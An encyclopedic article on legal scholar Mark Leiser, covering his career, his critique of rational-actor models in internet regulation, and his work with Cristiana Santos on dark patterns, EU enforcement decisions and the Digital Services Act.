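# Mark Leiser: legal scholar of digital manipulation

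## Training, posts and teaching

Mark Leiser is a legal scholar who studies how websites, apps and AI systems manipulate the people who use them, and what European law can do about it. He trained at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, worked for several years at two Dutch universities, and is now an associate professor at the Riga Graduate School of Law in Latvia. He also runs a consultancy. Much of his work concerns dark patterns, designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make.

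### Dark patterns and deceptive design

Harry Brignull, a user interface design specialist, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, Leiser quotes Brignull's original definition of a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", such as buying overpriced insurance with another purchase. Brignull registered darkpatterns.org and built a public library of patterns, with the stated aim of naming and shaming deceptive user interfaces.

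In *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, Leiser (2024) gives the example of Ryanair's website, where the airline pre-selected additional purchases that the customer might not want. A traveller who needs only a seat has to notice the extras and remove them, and may pay for them by clicking through too quickly. This pattern is in the user interface, the part of a service that the user sees and operates, so anyone who looks at the screen can find it.

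Suppose a booking site used its records of each customer to work out which extra that person was least likely to refuse, and when to offer it. (Leiser does not claim that Ryanair does this.) Every screen would look ordinary, and an inspector working from screenshots would probably miss the manipulation, because it would lie in the system architecture, meaning the code, data flows and algorithms beneath the interface.

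Leiser uses "deceptive design" as the wider term, covering both the pre-selected box and the hidden targeting, but he has not always distinguished it from "dark patterns". In *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, Leiser and Santos (2024) use the two terms interchangeably. In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, Leiser treats dark patterns as the narrower category and warns that some deceptive design falls outside the legal definitions. Brignull's website, now called deceptive.design, also changed its vocabulary, but for an unrelated reason. According to Deceptive Patterns' *About us*, the World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab advised the site to drop "dark" because the word might reinforce harmful stereotypes.

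Four EU laws recur throughout Leiser's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 protects consumers from misleading and aggressive practices by traders, online and offline. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, and its Article 25 bans online platforms from using interfaces that mislead or manipulate users. According to The Regulatory Review, the AI Act imposes requirements that vary with the risk an AI system poses, and Article 5 of the Act bans the most harmful uses, including certain kinds of manipulation.

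On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would repeal the second of these laws, the UCPD, and replace it with a directly applicable regulation (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

Leiser's criticism of these laws also draws on the difference between interface and architecture. Because Article 25 of the DSA covers only the interface, Leiser compares it to a rule that dictates the colour of a homeowner's walls and the fabric of the curtains but leaves the foundations unregulated.

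### Career

Leiser earned his law degree in 2010 and his doctorate in 2018, both at Strathclyde, according to the career record published by the Riga Graduate School of Law. He taught at the London School of Economics from March 2015 to July 2019 and also held a lectureship at the University of Leicester from July 2017 to July 2018.

In July 2018 Leiser became an assistant professor at Leiden Law School, working in eLaw, its Center for Law and Digital Technologies. In his early research, summarized in the poster *Rationality's role in the online environment*, he examined whether regulators go wrong by assuming that internet users choose rationally. According to an undated biography from CPDP, an annual Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection, he applied findings from cognitive and social psychology and behavioural economics to internet regulation.

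One project from the Leiden years applied this approach to elections. Leiden University's *Mark Leiser part of winning consortium* (2021) announced a grant of €1.5 million from the Volkswagen Foundation for research on political microtargeting, in which campaigners use personal data to fit advertisements to each voter's susceptibilities and biases. Leiden's partners included the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the University of Bristol and Northeastern University in Boston. The consortium planned to design online services that operate openly and in the user's interest, and to help people recognise manipulation and guard against it. It also aimed to measure what the public knew about microtargeting, find out which countermeasures worked, and turn the findings into regulation.

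On 1 May 2022 Leiser began a one-year, non-residential fellowship at the University of Milan's Coordinated Research Center in Information Society and Law (ISLC). Leiden University's *Mark Leiser appointed International Research Fellow* (2022) presented the fellowship as a way to inform policy on data protection, consumer protection and digital technology. ISLC's *Mark Leiser* lists a second fellowship for 2023 to 2025, earlier work at Sciences Po in Paris, a visiting position at Yeditepe University in Istanbul, and three best-paper awards from BILETA, a British conference on technology law.

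He moved to Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2022, again as an assistant professor, and joined its Amsterdam Law and Technology Institute. His 2024 articles list that affiliation. On 17 April 2024 he gave a lecture in Ireland on the DSA and freedom of expression, and Maynooth University's notice of it, *Mark Leiser raises questions about the EU's Digital Services Act* (2024), introduced him as a regulatory theorist at VU. The post ended in 2024, and he no longer works there.

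It is unclear exactly when Leiser left Leiden. The Riga Graduate School of Law's career record lists his Leiden post as running from July 2018 to the "present", which would mean that he held assistant professorships at two Dutch universities at once. The author's note to his 2026 book describes him as formerly of both, and the dated evidence supports the note. Leiden still called him "eLaw's own" in its report on a mid-2022 conference panel, but Leiser (2026), in *Open-Access Digital Law Lecture Series*, dated August of that year, lists only two positions, one in Riga and one at his own company. The Riga entry therefore looks out of date. He may have kept a smaller role at Leiden after his assistant professorship ended, since ISLC lists him as a research fellow and thesis coordinator there on a page that runs to 2025.

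Leiser became a visiting professor at Riga Graduate School of Law in 2019, while he was at Leiden, and kept the position through his years at VU. By August 2026 the school had made him Associate Professor of AI, Digital Regulation and Disruptive Technology, although several profiles still give the older title. He holds the post from a distance, giving Scotland as his base in the school's interview *Mark teaches Digital Regulation, Disruptive Technology for Masters students*.

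### Teaching

At Leiden, Leiser coordinated theses for the advanced master's in law and digital technologies, a degree for students who already hold a master's. According to Leiden University, the coordinator explains the timetable and rules at information sessions where supervisors also present their research. Students then meet their supervisors individually and attend two workshops on researching and writing a thesis.

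The programme dealt with dark patterns during his time there. Leiden University's 2021–22 course *Platforms and the Law* began with copyright and the liability of online intermediaries, then covered disinformation, political advertising and manipulative interfaces. The last two weeks covered models of regulation, including the DSA and the AI Act, which were both still proposals. Leiden's description names no lecturer, so it doesn't show whether Leiser taught the course. He did teach abroad for the centre. Leiden University announced a course on law and technology at Haifa University in May 2021, which he was to teach with his colleagues Bart Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga.

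He holds teaching qualifications from both countries where he has mainly worked: the BKO, the Dutch certificate for university teachers, and a fellowship of the UK's Higher Education Academy.

In Riga he teaches two master's courses, Digital Regulation, and AI and Disruptive Technologies. In the interview with the Riga Graduate School of Law he said that knowing the rules is not enough, and that he wanted students to understand the "theories, institutions and incentives" that determine how rules operate in practice. Asked for a must-read book, he named his own first, joking about his objectivity. He then recommended Michael Lewis's *The Undoing Project*, about the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research on errors of judgement underlies much of his field.

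Riga Graduate School of Law has also opened some of this teaching to people outside the degree through *Disruptive Technology*, a master's-level course that costs €200 and runs for most of February, partly in person and partly online. It carries three ECTS credits, or roughly 75 to 90 hours of work. The syllabus covers AI and big data, internet-connected devices, virtual environments and brain-computer interfaces. Participants discuss when personalisation becomes manipulation and what meaningful consent looks like online, which are also recurring questions in Leiser's research.

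Leiser probably reaches his widest audience on YouTube, where he has put out five series of free lectures. Three follow books that he wrote or co-edited. Another covers the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to the GDPR and related laws, and the fifth sets out what he thinks the Digital Fairness Act should contain. He planned 40 lectures in all. In August 2026, three months before the Commission published its proposal for the Act, only the first of the five lectures on it was available.

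### Advisory and commercial work

In his own profile on deceptive.design, Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser*, Leiser states that his work has informed the European Commission, including the team responsible for the UCPD, as well as several national governments and the OECD, which published a report on dark patterns in 2022. For 2023 and 2024 he lists presentations to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets, the consumer authorities of the EU and an international network of enforcement agencies. Riga Graduate School of Law's *Deceptive Design, Addictive Platforms and AI*, a notice for a public talk, adds the UN, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe to his audiences.

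The profile claims only that Leiser presented research to the British regulator, which is less than advising it. In the Dutch authority's case, he also claims to have contributed to government reports on dark patterns.

Other records support parts of the list. Leiden University's *‘Standing Room Only’ at eLaw’s CPDP Panel* describes a discussion that Leiser chaired in Brussels in 2022 before more than 300 people. The panel included two academics, a director of the European consumer organisation BEUC, and Egelyn Braun, who led the Commission's UCPD team. They discussed whether consumer law could reach manipulative design that data protection law had failed to stop, and Braun concluded that the directive had "untapped potential". The event shows that Leiser and the team knew each other's work, but not what he advised or whether the Commission acted on it. The source for the advice is again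 Leiser, who mentions his contributions to the team's policy work in his 2024 article on the AI Act.

The Dutch government's official publications site carries Leiser's report *Deceptive Design and Minors*, which examines how games and social media influence children. Its case studies cover loot boxes (paid-for random rewards in games), endless scrolling and TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Leiser recommends regular compulsory audits of platforms' algorithms, and design standards for children that would rule out loot boxes and countdown timers. He also wants regulators to have tools for detecting manipulation in a system's architecture, which checking only the interface can miss.

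His longest-running public role is at deceptive.design. In an earlier version of his profile, Deceptive Patterns called him the legal expert behind the website and its database of enforcement decisions, and said he had advised on the law of deceptive design since 2018. Brignull started the site as a designer's campaign. With Leiser, Cristiana Santos of Utrecht University and the researcher Kosha Doshi, the site began to link each type of pattern to the laws it breaks and the fines companies have paid. Leiser is now on its core team.

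He also sells advice on the subject as director of DigiData Consulting, and on his deceptive.design profile he invites enquiries about expert-witness work in cases on dark patterns, consumer protection and manipulation by AI. The profile does not identify his clients or show whether he appears for companies or for the people suing them. Either way, he has a commercial interest in the field, since a law that treats more conduct as deceptive design creates more work for consultants and expert witnesses who specialise in it. The profile is the main source for his advisory record, but it also advertises these services.

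## The early theory: internet users are not rational choosers

Leiser's work on manipulation grew out of an argument about how regulators picture the people they regulate. In 2016, while a doctoral student at Strathclyde, he criticised two influential theories of internet regulation, by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and by Andrew Murray. Both theorists represent the individual as a dot, and Leiser objected that they assume this individual makes far better decisions than real internet users do.

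### The dots

In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) explains his model with the example of a smoker. The law bans smoking on aeroplanes, and social norms oblige a smoker to ask the other passengers before lighting up in a car. The market sets the price of cigarettes, and their physical design also constrains the smoker, since a strong smell limits where people can smoke them. Lessig calls the smoker a "pathetic dot" in the middle of these four constraints, and a change in one can reinforce or undermine another. On the internet, code takes the place of physical design. A site that requires a password keeps people out much as a locked door does.

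*The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* cites Murray's argument that the dots, or individuals, are connected to one another and draw the regulator into a dialogue, so the rules change along with society. On this view, a regulator cannot treat people as isolated individuals, because they discuss regulation with one another and push back together.

In a 2016 article about these dots, Leiser objected that Lessig and Murray both assume a rational actor, someone with a complete set of preferences who can gather all the necessary information and pick the best option. Research in psychology and economics shows that people do not decide in this way. They rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that spare them from weighing all the information. These shortcuts produce systematic errors, which lean in the same direction across many people and so do not cancel out. Leiser concluded that models of regulation based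 on rationality start from a false premise and that online behaviour is "not rational at all".

One case Leiser cites is *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court enforced a clause in a cruise line's small print that fixed where passengers could sue. The passengers had conceded that the company communicated the clause to them, as far as "three pages of fine print" can be communicated, and the court did not examine how well informed they were. As Leiser understands it, the person represented by Lessig's dot would have read all three pages and weighed the clause against the fare.

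In the poster from his Leiden years, Leiser extends the criticism to nearly all mainstream regulatory design, including Emily Laidlaw's theory of internet gatekeepers. He adds that people online lack many of the cues that older forms of communication provide, and that they do not calculate the risks before entering a contract or sharing personal data. He argues that deceivers understood this before regulators did.

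### Two schools of psychology

Leiser draws on two bodies of research that disagree about how well mental shortcuts work. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics-and-biases school, which studies the errors these shortcuts cause. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall a case of it, so a widely reported plane crash makes flying seem more dangerous than it is. Because these errors are predictable, marketers can exploit them.

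Researchers in the fast-and-frugal school, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, study when shortcuts succeed. They describe an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each suited to certain situations. For example, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger can pick the one they have heard of. This takes almost no effort and is usually right, because large cities get more coverage. Gigerenzer and his colleagues would call it a sensible way to decide with little time and knowledge.

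This second school considers it reasonable to use a shortcut that suits its environment, even without all the information, so its research does not support the conclusion that online behaviour is "not rational at all". It supports the narrower claim, probably more useful to Leiser, that a good shortcut can fail once somebody else controls the cues. For example, choosing the option you have heard of works when guessing which of two cities is larger, but on a shopping site it favours whichever brand bought the most advertising.

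The first school does not fully support his claim either, because evidence that people often make errors, even systematic ones, does not show that they never decide rationally. In *AstroTurfing, 'CyberTurfing' and other online persuasion campaigns*, Leiser (2016) concedes that shortcuts lead to good outcomes "in most instances" and only occasionally to serious errors. The poster is also more careful than the dots article, and its version of the theory fits the psychology much better. In it, Leiser describes users as prone to act "less than rationally" and asks regulators to study both the type of decision and the environment in which people make it. He also replaces the dot with a "free-flowing amoeba", whose surroundings can amplify the influences on it.

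### Do Lessig and Murray need a rational actor?

Some of Lessig's examples do sound like the theory Leiser attacks. Lessig describes each constraint as a cost to the dot. He imagines a government that punishes car radio theft with life in prison, so that thieves who understood the risk might no longer find stealing worthwhile. But this example assumes only that thieves respond to a very large change in the penalty, not that they have complete preferences or full information.

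The model requires even less of people when the constraint is code. In an appendix, Lessig observes that a lock stops a thief even if the thief doesn't know it is there. Law and norms work only if people know something about them, but once people have absorbed a rule, it can restrain them even when they would gain by breaking it. Lessig's dot therefore cannot represent someone who strictly weighs costs and benefits, because such a person would break the rule in that case.

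Lessig's examples of regulation through architecture even include designs that take advantage of how people feel about waiting. A hotel received complaints about its slow lifts, put mirrors beside the doors, and the complaints ended. An airline whose passengers resented waiting for their bags parked its planes further from the baggage hall, so that people spent the time walking. Neither change made anything faster. These examples would make little sense if Lessig thought people judged a delay only by its length.

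Leiser's objection is therefore strongest against rules that depend on people noticing and weighing something, such as a contract term or a warning, and much weaker against code. His later work supports this, because he kept Lessig's idea that architecture regulates behaviour and used it to analyse manipulation.

Murray's position is harder to assess because his idea of a dialogue does not obviously depend on rational actors. A community can bargain with a regulator even if its members reason badly. But the regulator has to hear what people actually think, and an organised campaign can fake public opinion. This may be the more serious problem for Murray, and Leiser wrote about such campaigns in his other 2016 article.

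Neither Lessig nor Murray appears to have published a reply to Leiser. Other critics of the pathetic dot have different complaints. Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, had already attacked the role that Lessig gives to the market. *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* objects that the dot is too passive. One of its examples is the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which raised the question of what its community would accept when it changed how it verifies transactions.

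### Fake grassroots opinion

Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support. The name plays on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Leiser calls the online form "CyberTurfing" and gives many commercial examples. One is a blog about a couple who drove across America, slept in Wal-Mart car parks and kept meeting happy employees. The blog did not mention that a group formed by Wal-Mart's public relations firm was paying for the trip.

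Fake reviews show the psychology more clearly. In 2013 investigators for New York's attorney general posed as clients with bad reviews and called companies that offered to improve businesses' online reputations. Several immediately offered to write false reviews. Nineteen companies agreed to stop and paid a total of $350,000.

Suppose that one of these companies writes forty reviews of a spa under forty names. Leiser argues that this exploits the repetition heuristic, which leads people to find a claim more credible the more people report it. He cites experiments in which a favourable piece of information carried more weight when researchers gave it to several members of a group than when they gave it to only one. The experiments studied groups rather than strangers reading reviews, so applying the results to the spa is Leiser's inference, though a plausible one.

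Forty fake reviews would also mislead a perfectly rational reader, because forty satisfied customers are better evidence than one, and the reader's only mistake is to believe that the customers exist. Leiser calls online astroturfing "a deceit on the rational actor", even though he denies that rational actors exist. He also accepts that following other people can reflect a "rational motive", since they may know something useful. The heuristic helps explain why the trick works even when done clumsily. If all forty reviews used the same phrases, a careful reader would suspect a single author and count them once, but a reader who relied on repetition would still count forty.

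Consumer law does cover the spa. The UCPD contains a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and item 22 bans traders from falsely posing as consumers. Leiser notes that the offence could lead to two years in prison in the UK at the time. Because the ban is absolute, a prosecutor does not have to show how an average consumer would have reasoned, so this part of the law does not depend on the assumption Leiser criticises.

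The assumption matters more where the law applies a general test. Leiser describes how the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. Showing that only gullible or inattentive people believe it does not prove deception. But people who use mental shortcuts are inattentive much of the time, so the test may leave them unprotected when they most need it.

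Leiser thinks the largest gap is political. The UCPD protects consumers' economic interests against traders. If the company that wrote the spa's reviews were also paid to write forty posts from invented voters in support of a tax cut, the directive would not apply, because nobody would be buying anything. Leiser considers the political version more harmful, and he proposes regulating the paid messenger so that the state does not have to judge what the posts say.

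Under his plan, political marketing companies would disclose their backers to the UK's Electoral Commission, and spending rules would also apply outside election periods. Courts could order social media sites to close deceptive accounts. Leiser also wanted software that looks for suspicious patterns in how messages spread, so that nobody would have to rule on their content. He acknowledged that once a fake campaign attracts real supporters, it spreads in the same pattern as a genuine one. The software therefore has to detect fake campaigns early, when there is the least evidence to find.

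### From fake reviews to fake news

Three years later, Leiser applied the same psychology to elections in *Regulating Computational Propaganda*, which defines fake news as deceptive, authentic-looking content that exploits cognitive biases and errors in judgement to advance a commercial or political agenda, and whose creator does not submit to content regulation. The definition makes that psychology part of a proposed legal category. A regulator can check whether a story is false, but would find it much harder to prove that its author meant to exploit a bias.

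"Computational propaganda" is his term for propaganda that automated systems make cheaper and easier to spread. His clearest example is the Facebook "dark post", an advertisement that only its targets can see. According to Leiser, a campaign could send 100 versions of an advertisement to 100 groups, and Facebook would add together the likes and shares from all of them. If each version attracted 50 likes, every group would see an advertisement with 5,000. He compares this to astroturfing, with Facebook's software supplying the false popularity. The comparison is apt, but he relies on an article by a marketing agency for the claim that Facebook combines the counts.

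Other research he cites points to modest effects. In one study, targeted political advertisements mobilised young voters in competitive districts but affected fewer than 2% of voters. In another, 90% of respondents had shared no stories from fake news sites. Leiser uses the second finding to argue that ordinary users are rarely to blame for the spread of fake news. The finding also counts against the idea that people online are generally irrational.

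His remedy is to license political advertisers. Britain bans political advertising on television but left it largely unregulated online, even though parties spent £1.6 million on Facebook and Google in the 2015 election, twice what they spent on campaign broadcasts. Under Leiser's proposal, the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, would issue the licences, and platforms could not run advertisements from anyone without one during restricted periods. He considers it futile to ask Russian trolls to submit to the courts of England and Wales, and this is a good reason to place the duty on the platforms.

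He also wants every platform to keep a public archive of political advertisements, partly so that voters can compare the claims aimed at them. That reason depends on voters acting as rational choosers, yet earlier in the same article he says that limited attention and too much information make it hard for people to tell real content from fake. Few voters with those limits will search an archive. Journalists and rival campaigns have more reason to use it, and it makes more sense as a tool for them.

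### The seatbelt alarm

Leiser gave an interview for Leiden University's *Fall of Misinformation Series* while the DSA and the AI Act were still proposals. By then he was also working on interface design. In the interview he criticises the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that good ideas win in open competition. He says social media algorithms promote whatever gets the most likes and shares, which measure quantity rather than quality. This is the same repetition heuristic, now applied by the platform's software.

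His next example is seatbelts. A government can require them by law and run graphic advertisements about the danger of driving without one, but Leiser thinks neither works nearly as well as a high-pitched noise that continues until the driver buckles up. Lessig had made a similar point about seatbelts, listing a law, a public campaign, cheaper insurance and a car that will not start until the belt is fastened. Leiser's alarm is gentler than Lessig's ignition lock because the driver can put up with the noise and keep driving.

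Leiser cites no study for his ranking, and the measures are difficult to separate in practice, because a law can require carmakers to install the alarm. The example also does not depend on irrational drivers, since a rational driver would fasten the belt to stop the noise. The alarm does illustrate why he prefers design to information, because it works at the moment of the decision and the driver does not have to remember a campaign.

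For false content, he admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent of the alarm would be. He calls for better evidence on which changes to a platform's interface or architecture do most to stop people from posting, sharing and believing fake news. He suggests friction, meaning small obstacles that slow people down, and wants researchers to have access to Facebook's data. His articles on dots, astroturfing and propaganda could not provide this evidence, because in them he relies on other researchers' psychology and reports no experiments of his own.

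The interview also shows that Leiser had changed his mind about users. In 2016 he had called teaching people the danger of blindly absorbing online messages "a noble, but unachievable, aim". He now wanted to improve their ability to judge a story's accuracy, partisanship and the credibility of its sources. This view is closer to the fast-and-frugal school, since it treats people as capable of learning better shortcuts.

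A test of friction would have to measure the sharing of true and false stories separately. Suppose a platform asked a random half of its users to confirm that they had read an article before sharing it. If they then shared fewer false stories than the other users but just as many true ones, the prompt would have improved their judgement. An equal fall in both would mean that the prompt had only made sharing more tedious.

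## What regulators' decisions show about dark patterns

In his articles on internet users and fake news, Leiser relied on psychological research by others. For his work on dark patterns, he could also use the cases that regulators were bringing against companies. In his main study of these cases, he and Cristiana Santos found many about manipulation that users or inspectors could detect, but none about the deeply hidden, algorithmic kind that worries him most.

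### Using two bodies of law together

In *'Dark Patterns'* (2020), Leiser argues that regulators should combine data protection law with consumer law, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. He calls this regulatory pluralism. He published a version of the argument in 2022 as a chapter in a handbook on EU data protection law.

Leiser and Santos later collected two cases that illustrate the point. In 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the mattress company Emma Sleep over urgency claims, a category that includes misleading countdown clocks. Such a clock can hurry every visitor without using personal data, so the GDPR is little help and regulators have to rely on consumer law. In the same year the Belgian data protection authority acted against Toerisme Vlaanderen, the Flemish tourism agency, over trackers that visitors could not easily refuse. Consumer law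 is harder to apply to a public agency's website, where visitors usually buy nothing, but the GDPR covers public bodies as well as companies.

Leiser developed the consumer-law half of the argument with two co-authors. He and Mireille Caruana published *Dark Patterns: Light to be Found in Europe's Consumer Protection Regime* in 2021. The other, Wen-Ting Yang, had written her master's thesis under his supervision at Leiden and had started working on dark patterns at about the same time as he did. According to Leiden University's *Success for Leiser and Yang at BILETA*, most scholars approached the subject through privacy law, whereas Leiser and Yang used the UCPD and asked whether traders maintain a fair environment for dealing with consumers. Their paper won a best-paper prize at BILETA in 2022.

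### Around 118 decisions

In a 2024 study, Leiser and Santos analysed around 118 decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities, up to the end of January 2023. The regulators almost never used the term "dark pattern". Leiser and Santos knew of only one decision that did, by the Italian data protection authority against a company called Ediscom.

They therefore had to judge for themselves which practices counted. They classified these using the OECD's categories: nagging, obstruction, forced action, interface interference, sneaking, social proof and urgency. Obstruction, for example, includes making it harder to refuse consent than to give it. They then sorted the practices into three tiers by how hard they are to detect. The tiers do not rank harm, so an obvious trick can do more harm than a hidden one.

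Visible dark patterns are the easiest for regulators to find. In 2022 the French data protection authority acted against Apple over an advertising setting that was on by default and took many steps to turn off. Most users would probably never look for the setting, but an inspector could open the menu, see the default and count the steps.

Darker patterns take more investigation. The airline Vueling wrongly classified some third-party cookies as technically essential, so they stayed in place after a visitor clicked "reject all". On the website of the Belgian press group Rossel, the number of non-essential cookies rose after users tried to reject them.

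The cookie cases do not fit well with Leiser and Santos's conclusion that visible and darker patterns occur in the interface and the user's experience of it, while the darkest patterns are in the code. Nobody could tell from Rossel's cookie banner that the cookies were multiplying without checking what the site was storing on visitors' computers. Data protection authorities were therefore already looking beneath the interface, at least for cookies, which any browser can list.

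### The darkest patterns

Leiser and Santos divide the darkest patterns, which rely on algorithms, into deterministic and stochastic ones. A deterministic pattern follows fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. For example, an online shop's code might show a "last chance" message to every customer who has twice left without paying. The customers would not know why they saw it, but an auditor with access to the code could find the rule.

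A stochastic dark pattern can respond differently to the same input, often because it uses machine learning. For example, an online shop might train a model to pick whichever message makes each customer most likely to buy. The model might learn to pressure hesitant customers even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Leiser and Santos think that detecting such a pattern requires inside information, and that even the developers may be unable to explain it.

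This distinction conflates randomness with opacity. A trained model can give the same answer every time without its developers understanding why, while a loot box gives random rewards at odds its maker knows exactly. Opacity is the bigger obstacle for an inspector, because repeated trials can reveal the odds of a random system but not why an opaque one treats two customers differently.

None of the decisions in the study concerned a darkest pattern, possibly because regulators overlook them. People complain when they notice something wrong, and a customer who sees only one screen cannot tell that the shop shows other people something else. Even a researcher who compared many screens would have to rule out ordinary causes of variation, such as chance, timing and A/B testing, in which a company shows users different versions of a page to see which works better.

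The other explanation is that the darkest patterns are rare. A company that can get consent with a default setting has little reason to build a personalised system for the same purpose. Leiser and Santos acknowledge that there is no substantial evidence of widespread personalised dark patterns aimed at individual vulnerabilities, although they expect better data collection and AI to change this. Elsewhere in the article they write that it is "becoming evident" that most dark patterns are embedded in the underlying code, but the decisions they collected do not support that claim.

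Their method may also have contributed to the result. They looked for practices that matched existing lists of dark patterns, and those lists mostly describe things that happen to a user on a screen. A decision about a manipulative algorithm might have been left out of the analysis because it matched nothing on the lists.

The study has other limits, most of which the authors state. They did not try to find every decision, and they found more from data protection authorities because those were easier to locate. For these they relied on summaries, some machine-translated. They assigned the labels using their own legal judgement. They did not count how many of the decisions involved dark patterns, so they have no figures to support their statement that preselection and obstructed refusal are among the most common. At least one of the consumer-law examples is a complaint by consumer organisations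 about how hard it was to cancel Amazon Prime, rather than a decision.

Leiser and Santos take their main real example of a hidden pattern from the United States. Google kept storing users' time-stamped locations after they turned location tracking off, and in November 2022 it agreed to pay nearly $392 million to settle the case. This looks much like the Rossel case, since in both the user refused and the system kept collecting data. Yet they discuss Google under the darkest patterns and put Rossel in the darker tier. If they had classified the two cases alike, they would have lost either their central finding or their best example.

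The study shows that regulators could punish a wide range of manipulative designs under laws that never mention dark patterns. It provides much less evidence of how common hidden manipulative designs are. An independent audit of a random sample of large services, with access to their code and internal experiments, would measure that better.

### What investigators need

Leiser and Santos also run a public database of enforcement decisions on deceptive.design, with Harry Brignull and Kosha Doshi, whom the site now lists as a former contributor. Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025) used the database as the starting point for *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, a study of how regulators gather evidence. The study covered 27 jurisdictions in the EU and the United States, and they picked out seven cases in which the authorities had named dark patterns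 or cited research on them. Santos is a co-author, so the study is not independent evidence of the database's value. The original data contained only closed cases, so it would lag behind new practices by the length of an investigation and any appeals.

Investigators are less interested in catalogues of patterns. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the EU between January and April 2025. Six worked for consumer or data protection agencies, and the other three for a business, a policy-making body and a non-governmental organisation. The interviews covered software that detects dark patterns automatically. Academics build much of this software on the assumption that regulators will want it.

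The practitioners said they needed solid evidence that a company had broken a particular legal provision. A tool that only labels a button as "obstruction" does not provide that evidence. They also had to be able to account for every step of an investigation, which many academic tools do not allow. Finding more suspicious websites would not help much, since agencies can pursue only a few cases. Rossi and Parkin see more promise in software that keeps a traceable record of the evidence or finds deceptive behaviour that the interface does not reveal.

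This gives some support to the view that regulators miss the darkest patterns. An agency that can take only a few cases will tend to choose those it can prove, and a pre-ticked box is easier to prove than a manipulative algorithm. But the researchers interviewed only a small sample of people, recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also cannot show how many hidden patterns exist.

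They do cast doubt on one of Leiser and Santos's recommendations, that regulators should name dark patterns explicitly in their decisions to deter other companies. The label might help publicise a decision, but it doesn't help prove the violation. The database links patterns to laws, which is closer to what the practitioners asked for.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the DSA gives regulators a rule specifically on manipulative design. It covers interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

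Leiser and Santos think the ban in Article 25 is narrower than it sounds. It covers only online platforms, which store material for their users and make it public. An airline that sells its own seats is not such a platform, so the ban would not apply to Ryanair's pre-selected extras. Article 25 also exempts practices that the GDPR or the UCPD already covers, which Leiser and Santos argue includes almost every known dark pattern. They suggest that infinite scroll, autoplay and nagging may be among the few that neither law covers.

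They also doubt that Article 25 covers the systems behind the interface. They read its wording as aimed at conventional screens, which would leave out personalised nudges, voice assistants and virtual reality. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble mentions an interface's "functionalities", but they think a court would need some creativity to extend that word to algorithms.

The Act's definition of an online interface makes this easier than Leiser and Santos suggest. It covers "any software", including websites and apps, and a recommendation algorithm is software. They quote the definition in a footnote but make little of it. A court might still decide that an interface has to be something the user deals with directly, but Leiser's comparison of Article 25 to a rule about wall colours and curtains assumes the question is already settled.

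The Commission has used Article 25 once in a final decision. It fined X €120 million for three breaches, including the deceptive design of X's blue tick, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* confirms that this part of the case rested on Article 25. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

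Article 25 therefore still has some use despite the exemption. But the blue tick is visible to users, so the case does not settle whether the ban also covers a platform's algorithms.

### The addictive-design cases

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. Its preliminary view was that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, that it had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks.

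On 10 July, the European Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and asked for a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

On 6 November the European Commission went further with TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the algorithm responds to a user's interest in, say, videos about sadness by recommending more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission preliminarily found that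 it had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place.

These cases do not appear to rest on Article 25. The February announcement names no articles, but *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt, connects the TikTok case to Articles 28, 34 and 35. Article 28 protects minors. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to mental wellbeing, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

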